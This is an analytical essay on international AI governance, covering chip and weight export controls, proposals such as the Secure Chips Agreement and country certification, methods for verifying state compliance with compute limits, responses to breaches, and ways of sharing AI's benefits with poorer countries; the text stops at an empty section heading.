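Model weights can spread by theft or publication. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of the most powerful ones, which JD Supra describes as covering closed-weight models. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed most of the 2025 rule, including the export category for weights, according to Morrison Foerster. The United States has tightened its control over computing but abandoned its attempt to license exports of weights.

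For closed models, promising not to spread weights mostly means promising to guard them against theft. Belfield cites RAND's scale of five security levels and reports that no company met the third in 2024. A developer at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but stopping a foreign intelligence service takes the fourth or fifth. Someone who steals weights copies them and leaves the original in place, so a government might break its promise without knowing it.

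Know-how is even harder to contain, because it belongs to thousands of people who publish, teach and change employers. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes "do-not-assist" duties, under which member states would make it illegal for their citizens to fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research anywhere in the world. Members would also discourage experts from travelling to states outside the agreement and pay for former AI developers to move into safer work. A government could enforce parts of this against a company that opens a secret foreign laboratory. But it could not withdraw knowledge that people have already read, and many democracies would struggle to justify arresting someone for teaching mathematics. States could more plausibly promise to protect a narrow set of industrial secrets, such as methods for making chips.

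### The Secure Chips Agreement

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wants to use chips to reward countries for regulating AI. His Secure Chips Agreement borrows the clause in the Non-Proliferation Treaty that makes nuclear exports depend on safeguards. Members would not sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to a state unless an international AI agency had found that its regulation of frontier AI met common standards. He sets out four phases:

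1. Every advanced chip gets a unique identity, and its makers and sellers record each transfer in a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Auditors make random checks, and if a chip goes missing, the last recorded holder is responsible. Each company then has a reason to be careful about its customers.
3. Members require security features on the chips, which could report a chip's location or limit how many chips a user can link.
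4. Members stop selling to states that do not comply, and start again if those states come into line.

The supplier countries could complete the first three phases without anyone else's consent. Belfield says only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea need to participate actively in the agreement. He thinks they would not want to supply a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers through lax rules. Newer chips soon make older ones uncompetitive, so a state could not buy a large stock of chips, leave the agreement and stay at the frontier for long.

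Belfield expects resentment from countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy many chips and had no effective frontier regulation when he wrote. He also expects China to see the agreement as hostile. He replies that the American controls of 2024 cut China off from advanced chips altogether, while his agreement would offer a way to regain access.

That offer is worth less now that the United States sells H200s to China without asking how it regulates frontier AI. China would have to accept new rules in return for better chips than those it can already buy. Scharre (2024) makes a similar proposal in *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think*. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States would lead, and importing countries would have to track chips and know who uses them. Continued separate deals by the leading supplier would create the same difficulty for this proposal.

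### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose restricting both imports and exports. An International AI Organization would audit whether each country had adopted the common standards and could enforce them, while governments would supervise their own companies. A country's laws might, for example, require licences for large training runs, the companies behind them and data centres with more than about a thousand AI chips. A country without enough experts could ask the organisation to inspect its companies.

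Certified countries would then refuse to sell AI chips, models and other inputs to uncertified countries. They would also refuse to import AI products if any part of the supply chain involved AI from an uncertified country. In the stronger version, a country must write both rules into its own law to be certified.

This last condition is clever because it makes the trade restrictions automatic. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually takes political effort, and each government hopes another will make it. Under certification, a government would instead have to make an effort to avoid the restrictions. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one important market left, others might drop the requirement too.

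Aviation and shipping offer encouraging examples. The United States can bar a country's airlines if its aviation authority doesn't meet international standards, and ports can detain ships from countries that neglect maritime rules. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to work. But governments may attach trade penalties mainly to problems they already agree on, so the study doesn't prove that adding penalties would make a contested AI treaty work.

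The import rule is much harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. A plane has a registration and lands at an airport, but a car part whose designer used an uncertified chatbot looks like any other. A company can also download an uncertified model without going through customs. Trager and colleagues accept that controls on software would need to develop further. Members could realistically ban the sale of AI services from uncertified countries, but probably not every product that AI helped to make.

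Even this limited rule would give more countries some influence, because India, Brazil and the European Union could all withhold their markets, while only a few countries can withhold chips. If China learned to make competitive chips, an agreement based on chip exports alone would lose most of its effect, but Chinese companies would still want customers abroad.

### A comparison with COCOM

During the Cold War, Western governments ran a large technology embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). It began work in Paris in 1950 and eventually had 17 members, including Japan, Australia and most of NATO. COCOM had no founding treaty, but its members agreed on lists of military, nuclear and sensitive civilian goods, and each enforced them through its own law.

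| | COCOM | Secure Chips Agreement | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members withhold | Arms, nuclear goods and sensitive civilian technology | Large quantities of advanced AI chips | AI chips and models, plus access to members' markets |
| Who is excluded | The Soviet bloc and China | States without certified regulation | States without certified regulation |
| How an excluded state gains access | Members approve exceptions, for the most sensitive goods unanimously | It meets the agency's standards | It passes an audit |
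| Who enforces the rules | Each member | Each member | Each member, as a condition of certification |

COCOM lasted more than forty years because its members had a common enemy, and it closed in 1994 after the Soviet Union collapsed. Even with a common enemy, the embargo did not always work. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Soviet engineers also built copies of IBM's computers.

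Today's chip controls are closer to COCOM than to either proposal, because they exclude countries for who they are and not for how they regulate AI. They also lack one of COCOM's strengths, which was that a member generally needed its partners' consent before selling the most sensitive goods to the other side. The United States decided on the H200 sales by itself. Unlike COCOM, the two AI proposals give excluded states a reason to change their behaviour, but they assume that members would admit a rival that passed the test.

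### Can a coalition restrain countries outside it?

Critics of a halt argue that one country outside the agreement could build superintelligence while everyone else waited. The MIRI Technical Governance Team answers that a coalition doesn't need every country, provided it includes the United States, China and the main chip suppliers.

It argues that outsiders could not make state-of-the-art chips without the coalition's machines, memory and factories, and that the chips they already had would wear out and become obsolete. Members would move their own chips into monitored clusters so that outsiders could not secretly rent them. The do-not-assist duties would make it harder for outsiders to recruit experts. If a country went ahead anyway, the coalition would impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable the hardware. Countries that joined would get supervised computing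 power for beneficial uses.

Smugglers get large numbers of chips past the present controls, mainly to China. If China joined the agreement, smugglers would lose their biggest market, and the Chinese government would have a reason to help catch them. Countries outside the agreement would find it much harder to assemble a frontier cluster in secret, so the argument is still fairly strong for the very largest projects.

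It is weaker for small ones, because a country could hide the thousand or so H100s enough for a training run at MIRI's limit. The team concedes that better algorithms outside the coalition could cancel its advantage, but thinks this would take a state with few chips many years. MIRI's own high estimate of how fast the compute needed for training falls suggests that it could happen sooner. A poor outsider might not keep up that pace, although it could start from the open-weight models everyone already has.

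North Korea is also an odd example for the team. Sanctions made its nuclear programme more expensive but did not stop it. The world has lived with the result, but the team believes one uncontrolled superintelligence would be worse than a nuclear war. By that standard, a coalition that stopped nine projects out of ten would have failed. Governments that worry more about terrorists or cybercrime could regard the same record as a success, because each delay gives them time to strengthen their defences.

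The argument also depends heavily on China joining. If China stayed outside the coalition, it would still have its own chip industry and some of the world's best AI researchers, and nobody could seize its hardware without risking a war.

### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights makes them available to every country at once, so none of the trade rules above can then keep the model from spreading. Nonproliferation measures can work only before the weights are published.

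The best open-weight models now trail closed models by a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gap could be larger, because companies may have had equally good models before they released them.

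Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the delay at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of tasks models can complete. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on the Chinese model GLM-5.3. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since done somewhat better. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that it performed about as well on three simulated networks as a closed model from June. Neither model completed the hardest exercise.

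Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model identified the flaws from security patches that had not yet reached users. Software companies could reduce this risk by delivering patches faster, whether or not governments restricted the model.

Open models are also heavily used. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August Fireworks, an American company that runs such models for customers, was processing about twice as much text each day as OpenAI's developer service had at the end of March.

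The best of these models are Chinese, so the import rule could hurt American businesses if the United States joined Trager and colleagues' scheme and China failed the audit. The US government considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology.

A developer can also try to make a model less dangerous before releasing it, for example by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data. This probably has limits, because much of hacking is ordinary programming skill, which a developer could not remove without ruining the product, and because a user with enough computing power could train the model on the missing material.

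Governments could go further and promise to prevent the release of any weights that fail agreed tests for biological weapons or cyberattacks, and to give one another's testers early access to weights that pass. Defenders could then use the months after a closed model appears to fix the weaknesses it finds. Chinese officials can already block public AI services before release, but their rules would also need to cover published weights. Governments could easily check whether the promise was kept because published weights are public, but they couldn't undo a breach.

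### Do the controls protect safety or the leaders?

Critics object that export controls preserve the lead of the countries that have the chips and push everyone else to build their own. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. American demand and wealth explain part of that, but the controls can also favour American companies. The November rule requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters. A Malaysian company may therefore need a licence to equip a data centre in Malaysia when an American competitor there does not, even if the Malaysian company runs safer AI.

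The evidence that controls encourage a separate Chinese supply chain is also fairly good. As Bessent noted, China is ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy, and Huawei already designs AI chips that compete with Nvidia's inside China. But Belfield judged in 2024 that China was years, if not decades, from an independent supply chain, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team still describes its progress as slow. Continued smuggling supports both assessments, since few companies would pay smugglers for chips they could get as easily at home.

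China's models are much closer to the frontier than its share of computing power would suggest. Smuggled and rented chips may explain some of this, along with efficient training and distillation from American models. Whatever the causes, export controls on chips have done more to limit how much AI China can run than to keep it from acquiring advanced capabilities.

Belfield replies that the incentives to smuggle chips and build substitutes already exist under the present controls, so a Secure Chips Agreement would not create them. He also thinks that maintaining the controls preserves the option of using them later to support common safety rules. The first reply is sound, but the second was more convincing in 2024, because the option loses value as China builds its own supply and grows used to doing without Nvidia. If the United States wants to trade chips for safety commitments, it has good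 reason to make the offer soon, to Malaysia and Brazil as well as to China.

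## How could states check that the others comply?

A government that trades chips for safety commitments needs to know whether the other side is keeping them. Otherwise, two governments that would both rather hold back may end up racing. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls this the assurance dilemma. When asked in 2025 whether the United States would pause AI development if it became too dangerous, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too.

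Suppose, using invented numbers, that each government values the outcome at 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races while the other holds back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If the other government holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is the better choice only if p is above two-thirds. A government that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to comply will therefore race, even though it would most prefer that both hold back.

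Verification can raise p, and it can also deter a government that values a lone lead at 5, above mutual restraint. Such a government would cheat however much it trusted its rival, unless it expected the rival to detect the cheating in time and start racing too.

The framework in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) comes down to three questions, which are whether the state has declared all its large data centres, what the chips in them are doing, and whether the resulting model met the agreed standard. Inspectors would need to answer all three well, because a state that wanted to cheat would exploit the one they were worst at answering.

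### Finding undeclared data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace all but roughly a million of the rest. But knowing who owns a chip is not enough to locate it, and Epoch AI's public catalogue of large sites covers only 15 percent of the chips.

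A registry of every new AI chip, like the one Belfield proposes, would shrink the problem. Inspectors would then need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine checks that the American export agency could introduce within about a year, and suggest that they could later serve an international agreement. They rate sales documents as weak evidence because people can forge them, but they rate two newer methods highly:

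- An inspector picks chips at random by serial number and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby American embassy or trade office. An owner who has moved the chips abroad will struggle to do this. A treaty body would need its own depots.
- A trusted server sends a coded message to a chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Researchers have built a rough prototype for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version. A network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It could not locate chips in a warehouse, and a capable adversary might distort the timing.

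States can also look for data centres by satellite, which they can do without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for such a small building. In a test cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that. The cooling for 1,000 chips resembles a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state actively hiding its sites could conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They used only public evidence, so intelligence agencies may do better.

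At half their top speed, 10,000 H100 chips would perform 10^26 operations in about four months. In the same time, a container with 100 of them could perform 10^24, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would normally allow. Satellites could therefore help enforce a high limit, but enforcing a low one would depend on tracking chips before they disappeared, because satellites would be nearly useless for it.

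Verification would also depend on people, because a secret data centre needs builders, suppliers, engineers and officials, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues think states could set up whistleblower programmes and interview staff without new technology, and could pay rewards only for claims that somebody else can confirm. Nobody knows how well this would work in a country that punishes informers severely.

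### What the declared chips are doing

A nuclear inspector can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring how enriched the uranium is. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that computations leave no such physical trace, so a chip that has just trained a prohibited model looks like any other chip.

Cloud companies already record who uses their chips and for how long. Software can also recognise AI training from a cluster's power and network use, with 95 percent accuracy in the research that Ansari (2026) reviews in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. But the users in that research were not trying to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested the software on users who were.

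*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that would let inspectors record a data centre's traffic and recheck a sample. The device is fitted to the cables that connect the data centre to the outside world. For each batch of data, it computes a hash, a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. Inspectors keep the hashes and the operator keeps the data. The inspectors then choose hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility that repeats the computation without showing them the data. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the site handled.

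Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the device on real hardware, though they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would monitor only the external cables. It is therefore meant to keep the results of secret work from leaving the building, and other methods would have to detect the work itself. Inspectors would also have to make sure the building had no other connection.

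A similar method could check training. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals, and inspectors repeat the training between two copies to see whether they get the same result. Ansari reports that existing versions are not provably secure and cannot handle frontier training runs. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot of rechecking on a single rack of chips. It also says that the startup Lucid Computing has a government-funded team that tries to defeat its verification methods and publishes the results, including failures.

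Chips could also be designed to count their own operations or block prohibited ones. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began now, enough would be in use between about 2032 and 2035. Ansari estimates that at some point between 2032 and 2036, chipmaking could become too dispersed for a few governments to insist on new designs.

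### Whether the model met the standard

Inspectors first have to confirm that the model they test is the one the developer trained and will release, which they can do by comparing hashes of the weights. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes testing the model in a data centre that both sides have inspected. The data centre would run the agreed tests and release only the results, so the inspectors would not see the weights.

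That would show that a developer had reported its scores honestly, but governments could still disagree about whether the tests measured the danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore focuses on checking compute limits. It suggests that approving safety cases might be better, but that the field understands AI safety too poorly to say how inspectors would check them.

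The table draws on the ratings by Ansari and by Avellar and Grunewald, and on the design by Cankaya and colleagues.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and trade records | Who bought chips | Usable now | Forgery and resale |
| Satellite images and power records | Where large sites are | Usable now | Poor below about 10 megawatts |
| On-site inspection | Whether declared chips are present | Usable now | Needs many staff; cannot show past use |
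| Cloud companies' records | Who used which chips | Usable now | Misses privately owned chips |
| Chip registry, random returns, timed replies | Whether chips are where they should be | About a year or more | Misses chips nobody registered |
| Rechecking of traffic or training | Whether chips did the declared work | Needs research and testing | Unproven at full scale |
| Counters and locks built into chips | How much a chip computed | About six to eight years | Older chips lack them |
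| Chips that need several states' approval to start a run | That all of them agreed | Speculative | No prototype |

Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty between rivals needs most are generally the least mature. On-site inspection is the main exception. According to Fortune (2026), some AI company staff also warned in July 2026 that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

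### One training run, checked

Suppose a company declares a training run of 10^26 operations on 20,000 H100s, which at half their top speed would take 58 days.

Inspectors pick 60 serial numbers from the registry and ask to see those chips running. If 1,000 chips were missing, the inspectors would have about a 95 percent chance of noticing. They need to see the chips running because fake hardware can look real. A 2026 American indictment alleged that men linked to the server maker Super Micro had staged dummy servers, with labels and serial numbers, in place of machines already shipped to China. Sixty checks would probably miss the loss of ten chips, but ten chips would need more than three years to perform even 10^24 operations.

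The power meter should show about 20 megawatts for 58 days, but suppose it shows that level for 70 days. In the twelve extra days, the chips could have performed another 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU's threshold. The company says it had to repeat part of the run after a failure, which is plausible, and offers its own logs as evidence.

Inspectors would need to repeat some of the training to check this account. Say the company saved 3,000 copies of the weights, one about every 28 minutes, and filed each hash immediately. Inspectors choose 60 of the intervals between copies at random and rerun them. If the company had faked 5 percent of all the intervals to free the chips for other work, the inspectors would again have about a 95 percent chance of catching it. The reruns would take 2 percent of the original compute, or a little over three weeks on 1,000 H100s. To have the same chance of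 catching a company that faked only one interval in a thousand, inspectors would have to repeat well over half the run.

In December 2026, inspectors could count the chips and read the meter to confirm that the chips were present and busy. They could not reliably do the reruns at this scale, so they would have to rely on the company's logs and employees to learn what the chips were doing. They would also need to find out whether the company had a second site.

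### Inspectors and peer reviewers

The IAEA starts from each state's declaration of its nuclear material. Its inspectors audit the accounts, measure samples, seal containers and install cameras in housings that show signs of tampering. They also swab surfaces for traces of undeclared work and study satellite images. How often they visit depends partly on how long the state would need to make a bomb from its material.

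The International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared sites and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. It later began to assess each country using everything it knew about that country's nuclear activities. An AI inspectorate should do this from the start, since undeclared sites are the hardest to find. It would also need meters and cameras running between visits, because a thousand H100s could reach MIRI's training limit in twelve days, and even monthly inspections could miss an entire training run.

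The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, reviews governments instead of sites. Officials from other countries examine a member's laws, visit to see whether they work, and publish a report. A country with serious failings may go on a public "grey list" while it fixes them under an agreed plan. The worst cases go on a "black list", and FATF expects members to tell their banks to treat business with those countries as high-risk. Listing makes business abroad harder and more expensive. The United Arab Emirates, now a large buyer of AI chips, spent two years on the grey list before FATF removed it in 2024.

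Peer reviewers could judge whether a government really supervises its AI developers. Lennart Heim and others, whom Ansari cites, suggest that such reviews could begin without a treaty. But reviewers would be unlikely to find a secret training run. Listing also puts less pressure on powerful countries. FATF's 2016 review found that the United States did not comply with the standard on disclosing who owns companies, but FATF never put it on the grey list. In an agreement between the United States and China, peer review would be a useful addition to chip inspections but a poor replacement for them.

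### Secrecy

Giving inspectors more access increases the risk that rivals learn about a state's training methods, customers' data or military work. *Verification for International AI Governance* calls this the tradeoff between transparency and security. This tradeoff is worst when a state has to prove that it did *not* do something, because inspectors then need to account for everything its chips did.

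Hashes and a shared testing facility would limit what inspectors learn, but mechanisms inside chips raise another problem, because whoever can switch a chip off remotely has power over every country that uses it. Ansari expects importing countries to resist giving the United States that power. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose publishing the designs and requiring several states to approve any change to the rules on the chips. Ammann helped design one such system.

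The US and Chinese governments might not trust chips designed in each other's countries. Cankaya and colleagues cite research concluding that no single technique can rule out hidden changes to a chip by a highly capable adversary. In their design, passive splitters in the optical fibre let each side check the other's equipment without having to trust its processors. For the next few years, devices outside the chip look like the better investment because they could also work with existing chips.

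American and Chinese engineers would probably trust equipment more if they had developed it together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how the two countries could do this.

### False alarms

No published study reports how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as AI training. Bitcoin mines, smelters and chip factories also use large, steady amounts of electricity. Suppose a search covers 1,000 such sites, one of which is a hidden AI data centre, and the method correctly classifies 95 percent of AI data centres and 95 percent of other sites. It will probably flag the hidden data centre, along with about 50 other sites. Counting only sites that a second, independent method of the same accuracy also flags would cut the false alarms to two or three, but it would lower the chance of detecting the data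 centre to about 90 percent.

A government could not accuse a rival based only on the first sign of possible cheating, but it could reasonably ask to visit. The agreement should make such requests routine, so that a request is not taken as an accusation. It should also limit how many each side can make, because a rival could use the visits to spy or to disrupt work.

### What happens after a breach

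Inspectors may never prove that a prohibited training run took place, especially if the host keeps them out. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself. Inspectors could then report that they were denied access without having to show what happened at the site.

The IAEA's board can report a state to the United Nations Security Council, which decides what to do. The board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in September 2005, and the Council first imposed sanctions on Iran fifteen months later, in December 2006. That is far too slow for AI, since a frontier training run can take two months. The United States and China can also veto any resolution against themselves.

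A smaller country that broke the agreement could lose its chip supply or its share of the benefits. If a great power broke it, the most credible response would be for the other side to stop complying too. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty but did not withdraw until 2019. With AI, a similar delay could give the violator a lead that its rival might never close.

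States would therefore do better to agree on deadlines and responses in advance. For example, a government might have two days to explain a discrepancy and a week to admit inspectors, after which the other side could suspend its own limits until the matter was settled. A short timetable raises the risk that a false alarm will end the agreement, so the first suspension should be partial and easy to reverse. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude responses to violations from their analysis, and technical research on verification has focused much more on detecting violations than on how governments should respond.

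## Which benefits could be shared, and by what means?

A threat to cut off a country's share of the benefits works only if the share is worth having. O'Keefe left the details of that share vague. Dennis, Manning and colleagues give much more detail in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. They define benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to AI's economic and wider social benefits. By that definition an ordinary sale doesn't count, though a subsidised one might.

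### Why share at all?

One motive for sharing benefits is economic growth in poorer countries. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and most of AI's profits will probably go to the few countries that lead the industry. Automation could also erode the advantage that poorer countries have in labour-intensive work. Someone who cares mainly about reducing poverty would choose whatever raises incomes fastest, whether or not it involves AI.

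Another aim is technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology to suit its own people, without undue outside control. A government with this aim would prefer its own engineers and computers, even if renting from abroad were cheaper.

The third motive is geopolitical. A leading state may share AI to win customers from a rival, to get help enforcing export controls, or to persuade other governments to accept safety standards. It may also benefit when the recipient is safer. The United States gives China data on objects in orbit, for example, because collisions there endanger everyone's satellites. These motives can conflict. A country that wants self-determination will see dependence on an American supplier as a drawback, while Washington may see that dependence as the reason to share.

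### Computing power, skills and data

A donor can share the computing resources that developers use to build and adapt AI. Several governments could jointly fund a data centre, much as European states fund physics research at CERN, and reserve time on it for poorer countries. They could also pay for those countries to use cloud computing. Some cloud services let users work directly with the hardware, which suits experienced engineers, while others provide ready-made tools that are easier to use but allow less control. With either kind, the funder can increase or withdraw the allowance at any time. Donated chips give the recipient more independence, but the recipient has to house, power and repair them.

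Helping a country make its own advanced chips is much less realistic, because of the cost and expertise involved. Dennis and colleagues think packaging chips or running data centres would be easier industries to enter.

Training staff helps a country only if they can find work there. In 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there. Adapting AI to local needs also requires data in local languages. The company Cohere has collected such data for dozens of neglected languages through its Aya project. One proposal is a data trust, which would license data to developers in return for part of their revenue. These resources depend on one another, so a country that receives chips but has no engineers may get little use from the chips.

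### Access to finished models

Most people can benefit from AI without building it themselves. A government could subsidise access for users abroad, much as donors buy vaccines for poorer countries through the Gavi alliance. An export credit agency could lend foreign buyers the money to pay for AI, although the American agency approved only about $8 million for AI between January 2020 and September 2023.

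Companies could also charge less in poorer countries. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. That is $240 a year, at least a fifth of average income in any country the World Bank classed as low-income. Dennis and colleagues doubted that regional prices would spread, because customers in rich countries could disguise their location and some AI companies were losing money. But in August 2025 OpenAI introduced a cheaper plan in India for 399 rupees (under $5) a month.

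A subscriber controls very little, since the company can change the model, raise the price or leave the country. An open-weight model gives the recipient a copy that nobody can take back. Local developers can adapt it, as India's national AI programme encourages, but somebody still has to pay for the computers that run it.

### A share of the money

Money is the most flexible benefit, because the recipient can spend it on AI or on something it needs more. "The Windfall Clause" (O'Keefe et al., 2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high level, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. Companies might agree while such profits still seem remote. Under a similar rule at OpenAI, investor returns above a cap would have gone to its nonprofit. OpenAI dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of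 the company's shares instead.

Governments could tax AI profits and increase their foreign aid. They could also set up a fund that buys shares in AI companies and pays the dividends to poorer countries. The fund's income would tend to rise with the success of AI, and so with the disruption that AI causes. Donors would have to decide whether to pay governments or citizens. Paying citizens directly lets outsiders choose how to divide money within a country, but money paid to a government may never reach its citizens.

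The table compares the main instruments that Dennis and colleagues discuss.

| Instrument | Who could pay | What the recipient controls | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved time in a shared data centre | Governments, development banks | Its own projects, but not the hardware | Good internet and engineers |
| Donated chips | Governments, foundations | The hardware, subject to any conditions | Reliable power, cooling and engineers |
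| Staff training | Governments, companies, universities | Its own workforce, if people stay | Teachers and local jobs |
| Subsidised model access | Governments, or companies through lower prices | How people use the model | Internet, devices and support for local languages |
| Local adaptation of an open-weight model | Donors or the recipient | Its own copy of the model | Computing power, local data and engineers |
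| Global fund | Governments, companies, foundations | Depends on its votes in the fund | Workable projects |
| Levy on profits, or shares in AI companies | Companies and their investors | How to spend the money, if it comes without conditions | New laws or agreements, and a way to pay people |

Nearly all of these work badly without electricity and an internet connection. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access. In sub-Saharan Africa, 37 percent of people were online in 2023, and one study there found that 47 percent of people in cities were online but 12 percent in the countryside. A scheme that gives a whole country free access to AI may therefore reach mostly its better-off citizens.

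The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that develop frontier models. For the lowest two tiers, it suggests a small amount of local computing power supplemented by cloud computing. Taxes, aid or philanthropy would have to fund this, because the returns would be too low for private investors. Some governments also need help deciding what they want. In 2024, 84 percent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

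### What $50 million a year would buy

Suppose a donor gives $50 million a year to a country of 20 million people where the average income is $1,145, which was the top of the World Bank's low-income range when GovAI published its report.

Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If half the budget went on a building, electricity and staff, the other half would buy 800 chips in the first year, for about $25 million. They would draw about a megawatt, not counting cooling. Universities, hospitals and local companies could use them to adapt and run open-weight models, and the chips would keep working for some years if the donor left. But at half their top speed, 800 H100s could reach the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about two weeks, so under an agreement that strict, inspectors would have to monitor the donated chips.

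The same budget would buy a year of model access at $20 a month for about 208,000 people, or 1 percent of the population. At $5 a month, it would cover about 833,000. People would lose access when the funding stopped, but the country would keep whatever they had learned or built.

If the donor divided $50 million equally among 20 million people, each would get $2.50 in cash. Ignoring delivery costs, the donor could instead give 208,000 people $240 each, which is about a fifth of average income and would buy a year of the $20 monthly subscription. Very few poor families would choose the chatbot subscription over the cash.

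Cash is therefore a useful benchmark for subscriptions and chips. A subscription could do more good than its price in cash if one user helps many people. One that allowed a nurse to give better care to 500 patients a year would cost less than 50 cents a patient. Chips could also do more good than cash in a country that already has good engineers and spare electricity, but probably not in one that has neither. In the poorest countries, power lines and internet connections may well do more good than chips or subscriptions, with much less risk of misuse.

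### What governments have offered

The American scheme is an export programme in which the Commerce Department invites groups of companies to put together packages of American AI for foreign buyers. The department calls its *National SI Center* (International Trade Administration, 2026) the main national gateway for these exports ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026) reports that the department had received 78 applications by July, three times as many as it expected. A Commerce official spoke of "a race America has to win".

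In November the department chose 33 groups to receive priority for their exports in government reviews (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). Companies could apply for help with particular deals from 30 November, the Chinese news agency Cailian Press reported in *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026), that help is conditional, so a place on the list does not guarantee it.

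China offers training and membership of a new organisation. In July, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The next day, in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. He also promised joint centres for applying AI with six regional and international groupings, including the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. If a hundred countries shared the training places equally, each would get ten a year. The weather system looks more valuable because it could protect people who never use a computer.

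The United Nations has little money for its large plans. UN News (2026) reported that in February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion for a global AI fund, which he described as less than 1 percent of one technology company's annual revenue. Divided among forty countries, that would give each $75 million, enough to cover the budget in the example for eighteen months. More than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres for a UN training network, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*.

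The UN's development agency also has a joint scheme with the African Development Bank, the AI 10 Billion Initiative. In October the two were still moving it "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). Whitehead (2026) reports that it will begin with five countries.

### What recipients say they want

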